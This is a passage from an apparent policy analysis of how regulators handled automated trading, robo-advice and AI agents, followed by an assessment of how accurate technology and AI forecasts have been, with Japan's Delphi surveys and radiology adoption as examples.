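The judges who want more deepfake cases before they act are waiting for evidence that may never reach them. Regulators of automated trading wrote rules in response to a conspicuous accident, the flash crash of 6 May 2010. Automated financial advice has had no such accident. In 2023 the SEC, the US markets regulator, proposed a rule for it anyway, but withdrew the proposal two years later.

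### The crash of 6 May 2010

That afternoon the Dow Jones share index dropped nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered its losses, as FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reported. Staff from the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets, published their findings in September 2010. They traced the crash to one large sale by an investor who wanted protection against a fall in share prices. The investor set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reported that the investor used an algorithm that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

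An instruction to sell a fixed share of recent volume goes wrong when volume rises without new investors arriving to buy. Suppose 50,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the algorithm sells 4,500 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts back and forth among themselves and volume doubles, the algorithm sells 9,000. The official report described this kind of spiral, in which high-frequency firms resold contracts to one another as prices fell. Prices began to recover after the futures exchange's safeguard paused E-mini trading for five seconds.

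The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) quotes the staff's main lesson, that automated programs reacting to one another can quickly leave a market without enough willing buyers and sellers. This can happen even if no program malfunctions.

The official 2010 report on that year's flash crash did not identify Navinder Sarao, a London trader. In 2015 US prosecutors charged him with placing large fake orders that they said had contributed to the crash, and he pleaded guilty the next year. People still dispute how much his orders mattered. Regulators who wait for an accident get better evidence, but they do not always get a full explanation.

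### What limits and halts do

The SEC's Market Access Rule applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. The SEC proposed it in January 2010, before that May's flash crash, out of concern that some brokers let fast-trading customers send orders under the broker's name without any checks. The SEC adopted the rule in November, and the crash probably made that easier.

As the law firm WilmerHale explains, brokers must have controls that catch erroneous and duplicate orders and orders that exceed limits set in advance. In practice, software checks each order before it leaves the broker:

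1. It compares the order's price with the market, and blocks an order to sell a $25 share for $2.50.
2. It looks for repeats of an order that the broker has just sent.
3. It adds the order to what the customer already has outstanding. If the customer has used $9.6 million of a $10 million limit, the software blocks an order for $1 million, however sensible the trade.
4. It makes a similar check on the broker's own total exposure.

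These limits protect brokers and markets from a single firm's mistakes. They would have done little on 6 May, because the seller intended to make its trades and could presumably afford them.

Trading halts deal with sudden crashes like the one in May 2010 because they act on prices, whoever is trading. The US already had market-wide halts at the time, but they required a 10% fall in the Dow, which fell only about 9%. Regulators afterwards lowered the threshold and added a separate mechanism for individual shares.

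Exchanges now allow a large company's shares to trade only within a band, usually 5% either side of their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in those shares stops for five minutes, which gives people time to see whether the price makes sense. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops the whole market for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day.

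The 7% halt took effect on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The market reopened each time, but nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the halt.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, about a year after the Market Access Rule took effect, Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Some of its orders triggered a known defect in the software that sent orders to the market. According to UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*, the software could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. City A.M.'s *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013) reports that 212 customer orders led to about 4 million unintended ones.

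By the time Knight stopped the software, the firm unintentionally held $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies. It also had to buy back $3.15 billion of shares it had sold in 74 companies, according to the SEC's order, quoted by Courthouse News. The losses nearly bankrupted the firm.

The SEC found that Knight lacked adequate safeguards and had not properly reviewed the ones it had. In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million, in what SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

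Knight's unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion, or about $150 million a minute. If they grew steadily, a working firm-wide limit of $1 billion would have stopped the orders after about seven minutes, and the loss might have been closer to $70 million. The rule rightly required that kind of limit, but it left each firm to build its own controls, and the SEC acted only after Knight's had failed.

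Knight's penalty was about one thirty-eighth of its loss, so it can't have added much to the firm's reasons for being careful. A medical board that required clinics to have "reasonable controls" on AI prescribing would face the same problem unless it tested those controls. Clinics might also have less self-interest in being careful than Knight did, because the harm from their mistakes would fall on patients.

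### Six pages or three sentences

The SEC's rule did not cover futures, where the 2010 crash began. In 2013 the CFTC asked the industry more than 120 questions about automated trading, according to Faegre Drinker's *CFTC Withdraws Regulation AT and Proposes New Electronic Trading Risk Principles*. In December 2015 the CFTC published a detailed proposal, Regulation Automated Trading, which its commissioners had approved unanimously.

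The industry objected strongly, above all to a requirement that trading firms hand over their source code without a subpoena. The CFTC received 54 comment letters, held a public meeting, and received 19 more letters, all of which expressed concern. It published a milder version in November 2016, received another 27 letters, and then took no further action for more than three years.

In June 2020 the CFTC's commissioners voted 3 to 2 to withdraw the Reg AT proposal and 4 to 1 to propose three short principles instead, according to FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020). They adopted the principles that December.

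| | 2015 proposal | 2020 principles |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Trading firms, brokers and exchanges | Exchanges |
| Risk controls | Set types of control at three levels, later two | Whatever is reasonably designed to prevent, detect and reduce disruptions |
| Registration | Some trading firms would have had to register | No new registration |
| Source code | CFTC could demand it without a subpoena | No new power |
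| Testing of algorithms | Required | Left to exchanges |
| Length | More than six pages | Three sentences |

Heath Tarbert, the CFTC's chairman, argued that the 2015 proposal would have left a set of controls "frozen in time". Futures volumes had since risen by more than half, and markets had just been through record volatility. He added that Moore's law implied at least a tenfold rise in computing power, although the two-year doubling he cited implies a rise of about fivefold. He also thought exchanges understood the risks better than the regulator did and had good reason to control them.

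Rostin Behnam, who voted against both decisions, complained that the principles required nothing new of exchanges. The CFTC had said that exchanges were already dealing with most, if not all, of the risks. He also thought the wording was so vague that the agency could later interpret it however it liked, and punish an exchange after an accident for breaking a standard nobody had spelled out. Lawyers face much the same uncertainty under a general duty of competence.

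Behnam's main example was from autumn 2019, when the volume of data from trading in Eurodollar futures, a bet on interest rates, rose tenfold. He argued that compulsory message limits could have prevented this, which may be right. But the exchange fixed the problem without waiting for the CFTC, by raising its penalties for excessive messages and cutting off repeat offenders. The CFTC took seven years to get from its first questions to a final rule.

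Tarbert had the better case on source code and fixed lists of controls, but neither justified dropping the testing of algorithms. Knight's loss came from a known defect, and testing shows a firm whether its safeguards would catch one. A rule could have required tests without saying how to run them.

### Old duties for automated advisers

Robo-advisers are online services that ask customers about their finances and then choose and manage investments for them. In February 2017 the SEC's staff published guidance on how existing law applied to these firms. An adviser registered with the SEC has a fiduciary duty to put the client's interests first, and the staff said this duty also applied when an algorithm did the work.

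The staff concentrated on three parts of that duty. A firm had to explain in plain terms what its algorithm did and what it could not do, ask enough questions to give suitable advice, and test and monitor the software. In answer to those questions, a customer might say that she is retiring in two years but choose the riskiest portfolio. A human adviser would ask what she meant, but a web form accepts both answers, so the staff suggested that firms build in a warning or follow up on contradictory answers.

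This gave the SEC a duty to enforce from the start, and it proved useful against conflicts of interest. In 2022 Charles Schwab, a large broker, agreed to pay $187 million over its robo-adviser. The service kept part of each customer's portfolio in cash, and Schwab's bank made money by lending that cash out. According to the SEC, Schwab did not tell customers that its own analysis showed the cash would leave them with less money under most market conditions. But the penalty came more than three years after the misleading statements ended in 2018.

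### A rule before the accident

In July 2023 the SEC proposed rules to address this kind of conflict directly. According to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025), it worried that brokers and advisers would use AI and similar tools to influence customers for the firm's benefit and at the customers' expense.

A trading app might earn $2 when a customer buys one fund and $20 when she buys another. If the firm trains the app's software to increase revenue, it may learn to show the second fund first and to send alerts when she is most likely to buy, even though nobody told it to favour that fund. A broker's duty to act in the customer's best interest applies to recommendations, and a firm could argue that rankings and alerts are not recommendations. Telling her about the conflict would also achieve little, since the software might treat every customer differently.

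The proposal would have required firms to look for such conflicts in their technology and eliminate them or neutralise their effects. It defined technology very broadly. The part quoted in *SEC Withdraws Several Proposed Regulations* covers any "algorithm, model, correlation matrix, or similar method or process" used in certain ways, so a firm could reasonably have asked whether a retirement calculator or a spreadsheet counted. An insurance industry group complained of "broad and prescriptive compliance burdens", according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*.

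The industry's opposition was predictable, because it would have paid for compliance and lost any profit it made from steering customers. But the complaint that the rule was too broad was fair. A firm that had to examine every spreadsheet would have had less time to examine the software that sends the alerts, and might have dropped harmless tools that customers liked.

The SEC withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025, along with 13 others, and said it did not intend to issue final rules. If it returns to the subject, it must publish a new proposal and take comments again (Swan and Appelman, 2025, *SEC Withdraws 14 Pending Rule Proposals*). The evidence committee, by contrast, can still publish its deepfake rule whenever it chooses. The SEC had come under a new administration in January 2025, so its withdrawal of the proposal is weak evidence about whether the conflict is real.

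The proposals that failed were broad or prescriptive, while those that survived specified a result and let firms decide how to reach it. Accidents alone do not explain which rules succeeded. The CFTC's 2015 proposal followed two accidents and still failed, and the SEC had drafted the Market Access Rule, which survived, before either accident.

A more important difference is who loses money. Knight Capital's software error cost the firm itself $460 million and was obvious within the hour, so trading firms have their own reasons to want safeguards. When an app steers a customer into a worse fund, the firm gains while the customer loses a little each year, probably without noticing. Regulators can therefore reasonably wait for evidence of harm from trading errors, but waiting is a poor policy for conflicted advice unless they collect the evidence themselves. The SEC could have required firms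 to test whether their software favoured profitable products and to report the results, which would have been a much narrower process rule than the one it proposed.

### AI agents in 2026

US regulators have since relied on existing duties to govern AI agents, systems that can carry out a series of steps without asking a person each time. In its annual oversight report of December 2025, FINRA, which oversees brokers, warned that agents might act without human approval, exceed their authority, make decisions that nobody can trace, or pursue a badly designed goal at investors' expense. The report created no new requirements, but it suggested that firms consider restricting what agents can access, logging what they do, and deciding where a person must approve an action.

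The FCA, the UK's financial regulator, has taken a similar approach but paid more attention to where its rules might stop working. Its board asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to consider how AI could change consumer finance by 2030 and beyond. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), published in July, describes five roles a person can have as AI does more of the work. An operator uses AI as a tool, and a collaborator plans and acts with it. A consultant makes decisions after hearing AI's recommendations, an approver authorises actions that AI has prepared, and an observer watches while AI acts within agreed limits. As an observer, a saver might let an agent move her money between banks whenever interest rates change.

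Mills then asks at which role each part of UK regulation comes under strain.

| Regime | What it does | Last role at which Mills expects it to work smoothly |
|---|---|---|
| Senior Managers Regime | Holds named managers personally accountable | Consultant |
| Consumer Duty | Requires firms to deliver good outcomes for customers | Consultant |
| Boundary between advice and guidance | Decides when help counts as regulated advice | Collaborator |
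| Regulatory perimeter | Decides which activities need FCA authorisation | Operator |
| Operational resilience | Requires firms to keep important services running | Operator |

Under the Senior Managers Regime, a named person remains accountable when software acts alone, which offers an answer to the problem of the missing licensee. But that person must be able to show that they took "reasonable steps", and it is unclear what those are for a system that changes over time and that another company built. Firms asked for guidance, and the FCA published examples of good practice in October 2026, but BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) complains that they do little to clarify what it expects. Lawyers and their clients naturally prefer certainty, and they have more reason to here because a manager's career may depend on the answer, but examples are much easier to revise than rules.

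The regulatory perimeter is the more urgent problem. The FCA treats general-purpose chatbots as outside its remit, while a tool built to give financial advice would probably fall inside it. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, Fatchett (2026), a solicitor writing for financial advisers, thinks this position deserves serious scrutiny. Advisers compete with chatbots and must follow rules that chatbot companies need not, so they have an interest in a wider perimeter. But only about 9% of UK consumers use traditional advice, and most of the others would probably get no advice without a chatbot.

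Many people don't know which protections apply when they use AI for financial advice. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports on an FCA survey of 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who had investments or were considering them. Among the younger respondents, 44% wrongly believed that financial information from AI was regulated. In a larger survey, only 40% correctly said that someone who followed a chatbot's investment advice had no formal route to redress.

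In October the FCA asked AI companies for clear disclaimers, without setting a deadline. Texas took a similar approach in 1999, when it allowed legal software that carried a disclaimer. A disclaimer can correct a false belief, but it gives no remedy to a person who loses money.

Mills wrote that fast progress was no reason to "rush to write rules". He recommended that the FCA review the perimeter within three to six months (by 6 January 2027) and prepare stronger measures in stages. The FCA would move from one stage to the next on evidence of consumer harm, market distortion or firms exploiting gaps in the rules. This is close to a trigger, but Mills gave no figures. Harm will also be hard to observe, because people with no right to redress have little reason to complain. The FCA would need to look for harm through repeated surveys, or by asking the chatbots standard questions and checking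 the answers.

Mills's largest concern resembles the events of May 2010. If many firms rely on the same few models, their systems may all make the same mistake or react to one another, and no firm would detect this through its own controls. He also suggests that savers' agents could one day move money continuously between banks. Regulators can stop a crash in E-mini futures because every trade passes through one exchange, but savings move through many banks and payment systems, so there is no single place to pause them.

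The FCA is building six of Mills's seven recommendations into its current work. Jessica Rusu, its chief data officer, said in October that firms' reports of major incidents should cover significant AI failures and near misses. Such reports would give the FCA evidence before a loss as large as Knight's, provided that firms recognise their near misses.

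## How well foresight exercises have predicted timing

Mills looked ahead to 2030 to advise the FCA. Any profession considering an early rule has to guess roughly when a capability will arrive. Governments have organised such guesses for more than fifty years, in projects called foresight exercises. The experts have been fairly good at predicting what will happen but poor at predicting when.

### How a Delphi survey works

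The usual method is the Delphi survey, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US think tank, developed in the 1950s. Organisers list possible developments, called topics, and ask experts when each will happen. They then show the experts a summary of the group's answers and ask again. The answers are anonymous, so a junior researcher can contradict a famous one without embarrassment.

Suppose nine radiologists predict when software will read routine scans without them, and their answers are 2028, 2029, 2030, 2030, 2032, 2035, 2035, 2040 and 2050. The organisers report the median, 2032, and the range of the middle half of the answers, 2030 to 2035. In the second round, the radiologist who said 2028 might move to 2030, and the one who said 2050 to 2040. The median would stay the same, but the full range of answers would narrow, so the group would appear to agree more closely even though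 nobody had learned anything new about software.

The second round is supposed to let experts correct their own mistakes. It can also persuade someone with better information to give it up.

### Japan's surveys since 1971

Japan has the longest record of foresight exercises. About every five years since 1971, its government has surveyed experts on the next thirty years of science and technology. The first survey had 644 topics and the fifth, in 1992, had 1,149. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), a government research institute, has run the surveys since the fifth.

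In 2009 twelve panels of experts judged whether each topic in the first five surveys had been fully realised, partly realised or not realised. They put about 70% in the first two groups (Yokoo, 2011, *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*). The panels did not compare the forecast years with the actual ones, because it was often hard to say when something had happened, so a development that arrived fifteen years late still counted as realised.

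Most of the successes were also partial. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives the results from panels that assessed each of the five surveys about two decades after it took place.

| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
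| 1987 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The share of fully realised topics fell with each survey, but that doesn't prove that the experts got worse at forecasting. From the third survey on, more topics were about explaining something or a technology coming into wide use. Wide use depends on social conditions as well as the technology and is hard to judge, so panels often chose "partly realised". A profession that asks when a tool will be in routine use is also asking about wide use.

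The panels could also call a forecast "partly realised" when little of it had happened. In 1992 experts forecast that AI technology imitating the brain's thought process would exist by 2017. The panels judged that this had partly happened by the end of 2009, although no computer could then hold a sensible conversation. Yokoo lists it among thirteen topics from the 1992 survey that were realised more than five years early, all of them only partly.

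The panels also had some reason to be generous, since they were judging forecasts from their own fields in an exercise run by the institute responsible for the surveys. The newer *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), which NISTEP commissioned from the Institute for Future Engineering, used more outside evidence. Researchers searched press releases and news reports, then asked experts about the topics they could not settle. They covered 1,596 topics, mostly from the sixth and seventh surveys, and again judged about 70% fully or partly realised.

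Even if 70% were a fair figure, it would be hard to interpret. The organisers chose topics that experts thought plausible and mostly desirable, so many were likely to happen anyway. The surveys also inform government policy, and officials may have funded research because experts expected it to succeed. This would be a mild version of Collingridge's hedging circle, in which a forecast helps bring about what it predicts.

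The results were relatively good in health, the life sciences, the environment and security, and bad in transport and energy. Many life sciences topics also came early. Of 46 that experts in 1992 had expected after 2010, the panels judged 29 at least partly realised by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, only one or two topics came early. Yokoo warns against assuming that a difficult medical goal must be far off.

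Technical problems were the most common reason forecasts failed, but often another technology met the same need first. Experts expected drivers to navigate with fibre-optic gyroscopes and readers to receive electronic newspapers through scrambled broadcasts. They were better at predicting what people would want to do than which technology they would use. In 1971 they forecast a worldwide network for booking transport and hotels by 1980. People now book both on the internet, which none of the forecasts mentioned. A rule about booking travel over a network would therefore be more useful today than a rule about scrambled newspaper broadcasts.

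### Cloning and the spread of cancer

Experts' forecasts for cloning were too late, and those for preventing the spread of cancer were too early.

Experts in the sixth survey gave a median answer of 2015 for when scientists would be able to clone livestock from somatic cells, which are ordinary body cells rather than eggs or sperm. Shortly after the survey, in February 1997, scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first such clone. Experts in 1971 had done better, expecting a technique for cloning laboratory animals from body cells by 2000. Their accuracy was partly luck, but it shows that experts closer to an event do not always forecast it better.

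Yokoo blames the way a Delphi survey combines answers, because a median leaves out the few people who see a breakthrough coming. *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, by Yokoo and Koshiba (2016), describes a similar case from 1986, when physicists discovered materials that conduct electricity without resistance at much higher temperatures than before. A few months earlier, some respondents to a Japanese survey had hinted that this might come soon, but the published result reflected the majority view. Such a minority is hard to recognise in advance, because most minority forecasts are presumably wrong.

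Forecasts always put the ability to prevent cancer from spreading through the body about fifteen to twenty years away. Some surveys included the question under two separate fields and so produced two dates.

| Survey | Forecast date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1993 | 16 |
| 1982 | 1999 or 2003 | 17 or 21 |
| 1987 | 2002 or 2005 | 15 or 18 |
| 1992 | 2007 or 2011 | 15 or 19 |
| 2010 | 2023 for a drug, 2032 for general use | 13 or 22 |

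Between 1977 and 2010, the date experts predicted moved at least 30 years later. Each survey gave a date to plan for, but comparing all five shows that experts were no more confident in 2010 than in 1977, and that they seemed to answer "about fifteen years" when they didn't know.

### Why 70% and 25% can both be right

*Evaluating Delphi survey accuracy in transportation* (Niyazov, Maibakh and colleagues, 2026) found much lower accuracy in Japan's transport forecasts. It checked 167 topics from the 1992, 1997 and 2001 surveys, with 647 observations in all. Only about 25% of the forecasts were accurate, and aviation and rail did worst, according to HSE University's account of its researchers' work, *HSE Experts Reveal Low Accuracy of Technology Forecasts in Transportation*.

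The choice of field explains part of the difference from 70%, but probably not all of it. The 2009 panels had also found low rates in transport. Aircraft and railways last for decades, which slows the arrival of new technology.

The rest of the difference probably comes from what counts as success. The university says its figure means that three out of four forecasts were not realised, whereas the 70% includes topics that were only partly realised. If only full realisation counts, the broader Japanese surveys score between 10% and 28% after two decades, so 25% for transport is not unusual. On the same set of judgements, the 1987 survey scores 71% if partly realised topics count and 16% if they do not.

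Neither figure shows how many years a typical forecast was off. A forecast could fail the stricter test because the technology came late or because it never came. The difference matters to a medical board that wrote a rule based on the forecast, because the rule would be early in the first case and unnecessary in the second.

Maibakh and her colleagues also found that technologies in the middle of their development were harder to predict than early research or technologies already spreading. They suggest that the outcome at this stage depends on the market, because several products may work but only one or two may sell. For example, experts found it hard to foresee that battery cars would beat hydrogen ones.

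Many professional AI tools are at a similar point, since they have worked in a test but few practitioners use them. Sedasys passed its trial, but forecasts of its sales were badly wrong. The transport result may not fully apply to software, which is cheaper to replace than a railway, but it is a reason to distrust confident dates for tools that have just had a successful demonstration.

### Does the second round help?

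In the transport study, 26.4% of first-round forecasts were accurate, compared with 23.4% in the second round. If the 647 observations were split about evenly between the rounds, the gap is about ten forecasts, which could be chance. The result is weak evidence that a second round reduces accuracy and does not support the idea that it helps.

Researchers also disagree about whether the second round of a Delphi survey brings experts' answers closer together. *Biases in expert judgements in large-scale S&T Delphi Surveys* (Sokolov, Grebenyuk and Urashima, 2025) analysed five national surveys from Japan, Germany, the UK and Russia and found that in most cases the answers varied more in the second round than in the first.

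Yokoo and Koshiba found the opposite for dates in Japan's tenth survey, which covered 932 topics in 2014. The median date moved two or three years later for around 20% of topics, and the range of the middle half of answers narrowed for around half of them, often to about five years. The findings may be compatible, because a few extreme answers can greatly raise the variance, while the middle half excludes them.

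The survey had 4,309 respondents in the first round and 1,933 in the second. The first answers of people who responded only once differed from those of people who responded twice, and this difference was larger than the overall change between rounds. A profession that surveys its own members should therefore worry more about who replies than about how many times it asks. Practitioners who fear a tool and those who sell it may both be more eager to answer than everyone else.

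The dates in the tenth survey are also rough. In the first round, the median forecast for when a technology would work was 2020 for 245 topics and 2025 for another 362, together about 65% of the topics. The most common forecast gap between a technology working and society using it was five years. So many different technologies are unlikely to share a timetable, so a forecast of 2025 made in 2014 is better read as "in about ten years".

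NISTEP took some of this into account by basing its main analysis of the tenth survey on the first round, to keep a wider spread of opinion. Maibakh suggests replacing the second round with meetings where experts discuss why they disagree. Meetings might lead experts who expect an early breakthrough to explain their reasoning, but would also remove the anonymity that protects them.

### The UK, and a comparison of methods

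The UK ran a large Delphi survey in the mid-1990s as part of its Technology Foresight Programme. In *The UK technology foresight programme*, Brandes (2009) checked the experts' estimates and found their dates too optimistic. This fits the cancer forecasts better than the cloning forecast.

A wider comparison, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013), assessed forecasts made by many methods and found that they were as likely to be too late as too early. Forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend in past measurements, gave the most accurate dates, but the events that experts predicted were the most likely to happen at all.

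The comparison may overstate the advantage of quantitative methods, because forecasters can use them only where somebody has measured something for years, and those cases are probably easier to predict. A profession could extend a trend in an AI system's error rate on a standard test, but it has no such data for predicting when a state will let the system work alone. Professions can therefore use the more accurate methods to forecast when AI will be capable of a task, but mostly not to forecast when it will be permitted or adopted.

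Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than other forecasts, but could not explain why. Forecasts about AI since then have not been especially accurate.

### Forecasts of AI progress

In the summer of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 experts, mostly in the risks under discussion. They forecast alone and then in teams, where they tried to persuade one another. Most questions were about disasters in the distant future, but some were about the next few years.

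In 2025 the institute scored the forecasts on the 38 questions that had an answer by then. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but both groups expected much less AI progress than occurred. The table gives the average chance that each group assigned to the actual outcome. The first three rows cover standard tests of AI systems. The last covers whether AI would achieve a gold-medal score by 2025 in the leading mathematics contest for school students, which it did that July.

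| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY, questions on long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on every row, though still not well. The four questions are not independent tests, because anyone who underestimated AI in general would have missed them all. Events given a 10% chance should also happen occasionally. But four surprises in the same direction suggest that the forecasters misjudged the pace of progress.

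These results concern test scores, and the errors in forecasts of adoption may run the other way.

Forecasts for AI in general also depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. Their combined answers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had produced 2060. When the 2023 survey asked instead about machines that could take over every occupation, the date was 2116, 69 years after the 2047 estimate, even though the two questions describe nearly the same world.

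In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which puts new questions to several hundred experts every month. Many of the same people keep answering, so researchers can see when they change their minds. Researchers can also compare short-term forecasts with results while the panel is still running. Many of the questions concern 2030 or later, so nobody yet knows how accurate its forecasts are for the dates that matter most to a regulator.

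### What a rule-maker can take from a forecast

The Japanese surveys suggest that a profession can put some trust in experts' forecasts of which tasks technology will take over, but much less in their forecasts of when. Its own experts can draw up a useful list of capabilities to prepare for. If the expected date for a capability has moved later in every survey, as with cancer, there is little hurry. If the date has moved much earlier, as in the AI researchers' forecasts, the profession has a reason to look at that capability again, although a single revision may only reflect a change in mood.

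Ranges do better than single dates only if they are wide, as the tournament shows fairly clearly. If each group's average probability is treated as one forecaster's, a range covering the middle half of the superforecasters' expectations would have missed all four AI outcomes, because they gave each less than a 25% chance of being reached. A range covering the middle 90% would have included three of the four for the superforecasters and all four for the experts.

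The range that a Delphi survey reports is a weaker guide because it shows how far experts agree. Each of the nine radiologists may be very unsure of their own answer, but the range of 2030 to 2035 doesn't show that. Such a range can also narrow between rounds just because people have moved towards the group. A profession that runs its own survey should ask each expert for an early, a middle and a late date, and find out how often such ranges have included the correct date in the past.

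Rules can take years to write and approve, so a rule-maker most needs to know how likely a capability is to arrive before a rule could be ready. Estimating that likelihood doesn't require predicting an exact date.

Winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad can serve as an example of an AI capability that a profession might regulate in advance. In 2022, superforecasters typically expected AI to do this in 2035, and experts in 2030, but it happened in 2025. A regulator that relied on these forecasts and needed three years to write a rule would have started in 2032 or 2027, after AI had won the medal.

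Suppose instead that the regulator had asked for the chance of a gold medal within three years, and that having no rule when it happened would cost twenty times as much as drafting one in advance. Drafting would then be worthwhile if the chance was above 5%. The experts put it at 8.6%, which would have justified starting at once even though they thought the event unlikely. The superforecasters put it at 2.3%, so a regulator that consulted only them would have waited and had no rule when the medal was won.

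## Forecasts of adoption in medicine, finance and law

AI won a gold medal in mathematics ten years earlier than superforecasters typically expected. Forecasts of when professionals would use AI have more often been too early, although there are important exceptions.

A forecast of adoption can fail because the tool doesn't work well enough, the law forbids it, nobody will pay for it, or people keep working as they did before. A licensing board mostly controls whether a tool is permitted. If a forecast failed for one of the other reasons, looser rules would probably not have made it come true.

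### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. According to The New Republic, he thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten, a period that ended in 2026.

Gans, who was there, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The prediction that AI would take over the reading of scans was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice to stop training radiologists depended on much that was outside it.

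The advice was wrong. The number of active radiologists in the US has grown by about 10% in ten years, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, according to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff has grown by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

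Britain also has more radiologists than before. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* counted the equivalent of 4,396 full-time consultants, 4.3% more than a year earlier, and estimated that the country was still 32% short of the number it needed. The college campaigns for more radiologists, so its estimate of the shortfall is more open to dispute than the growth in numbers.

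Training a British radiologist takes almost six years on average. If Britain had stopped admitting trainees in 2016, it would have stopped producing new consultants in about 2022 and could not have resumed quickly. Few people followed the advice. Applicants for each British training post rose from about 4 in 2013 to 11 in 2025, though a trainee doctor writing in the New Republic knew a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

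Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that his prediction about AI replacing radiologists had been only about image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually. In Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he said he had made the mistake because he had based his idea of the job on a former student who only read scans and never talked to patients, and because he had not expected cheaper reading to lead to more scans.

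The second reason is that growth in the number of scans can offset the time AI saves. If AI cuts the time needed to read a scan by 20%, radiologists have as much reading to do as before once the number of scans rises by 25%. In Britain the number of complex scans rose by 5.9% a year between 2020 and 2025, and four years of growth at that rate would cancel the saving.

Hinton is right that demand grew, but AI's part in that growth is uncertain, and cheaper reading probably wasn't the main cause. The college attributes the growth to an ageing population, new clinical guidelines and doctors who order scans in place of other checks. Most British departments that use AI to interpret images say it has not reduced their workload, so there has been little saving to pass on.

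The limits of AI's capability explain part of the delay. The Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz told Knowable Magazine that even where AI is more accurate on average, it makes some mistakes that a person would not. Someone therefore has to check its answers. One British radiologist told the college that AI slowed the reporting of strokes because its findings needed checking and were often wrong.

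Payment is another obstacle. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. A hospital that let AI read alone would lose its income from scanning those patients, even if the software were perfect. Over three-quarters of the AI algorithms the FDA has approved are for radiology, according to AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice*, so the FDA has not been the main barrier to tools that assist radiologists.

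In 2025, 75% of British radiology departments used AI for some purpose, up from 69% in 2024, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*. The most common use was interpreting images, in 58% of departments. Of those departments, 13% said it had reduced their workload and 15% said it had increased it. Every clinical director in the country replied, but their answers are impressions, not timed measurements.

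Figures for individual radiologists vary more. In one survey, about 47% of 215 US breast imaging specialists had adopted AI for detecting cancer. Antonopoulos reports that 91% of radiologists in one network of 20 centres had used AI tools, but a network that presents its results at a conference is unlikely to be typical.

### England's Topol Review

Health Education England's *Preparing the healthcare workforce to deliver the digital future* (2019) is known as the Topol Review after its chairman, the cardiologist Eric Topol. It looked at how technology would change work in the National Health Service (NHS) by 2040. Its panels chose ten technologies and gave a rough timeline for their adoption at scale, but warned that future technology is "predictably unpredictable".

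The review expected telemedicine to be in routine use within a decade. It became routine in 2020, when the pandemic forced doctors to see patients remotely. The technology already worked, but experts could not reasonably have predicted when an emergency would remove much of the habit and some of the rules that had held it back.

The review also estimated how much time AI could save radiologists. It assumed that the country's 4,204 radiologists spent at least 60% of their time reading images and that AI could cut this by 20%:

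4,204 × 0.6 × 0.2 ≈ 504

AI would therefore free the equivalent of about 500 radiologists. The 20% estimate was based partly on breast screening, where two experts read each image and AI might replace the second.

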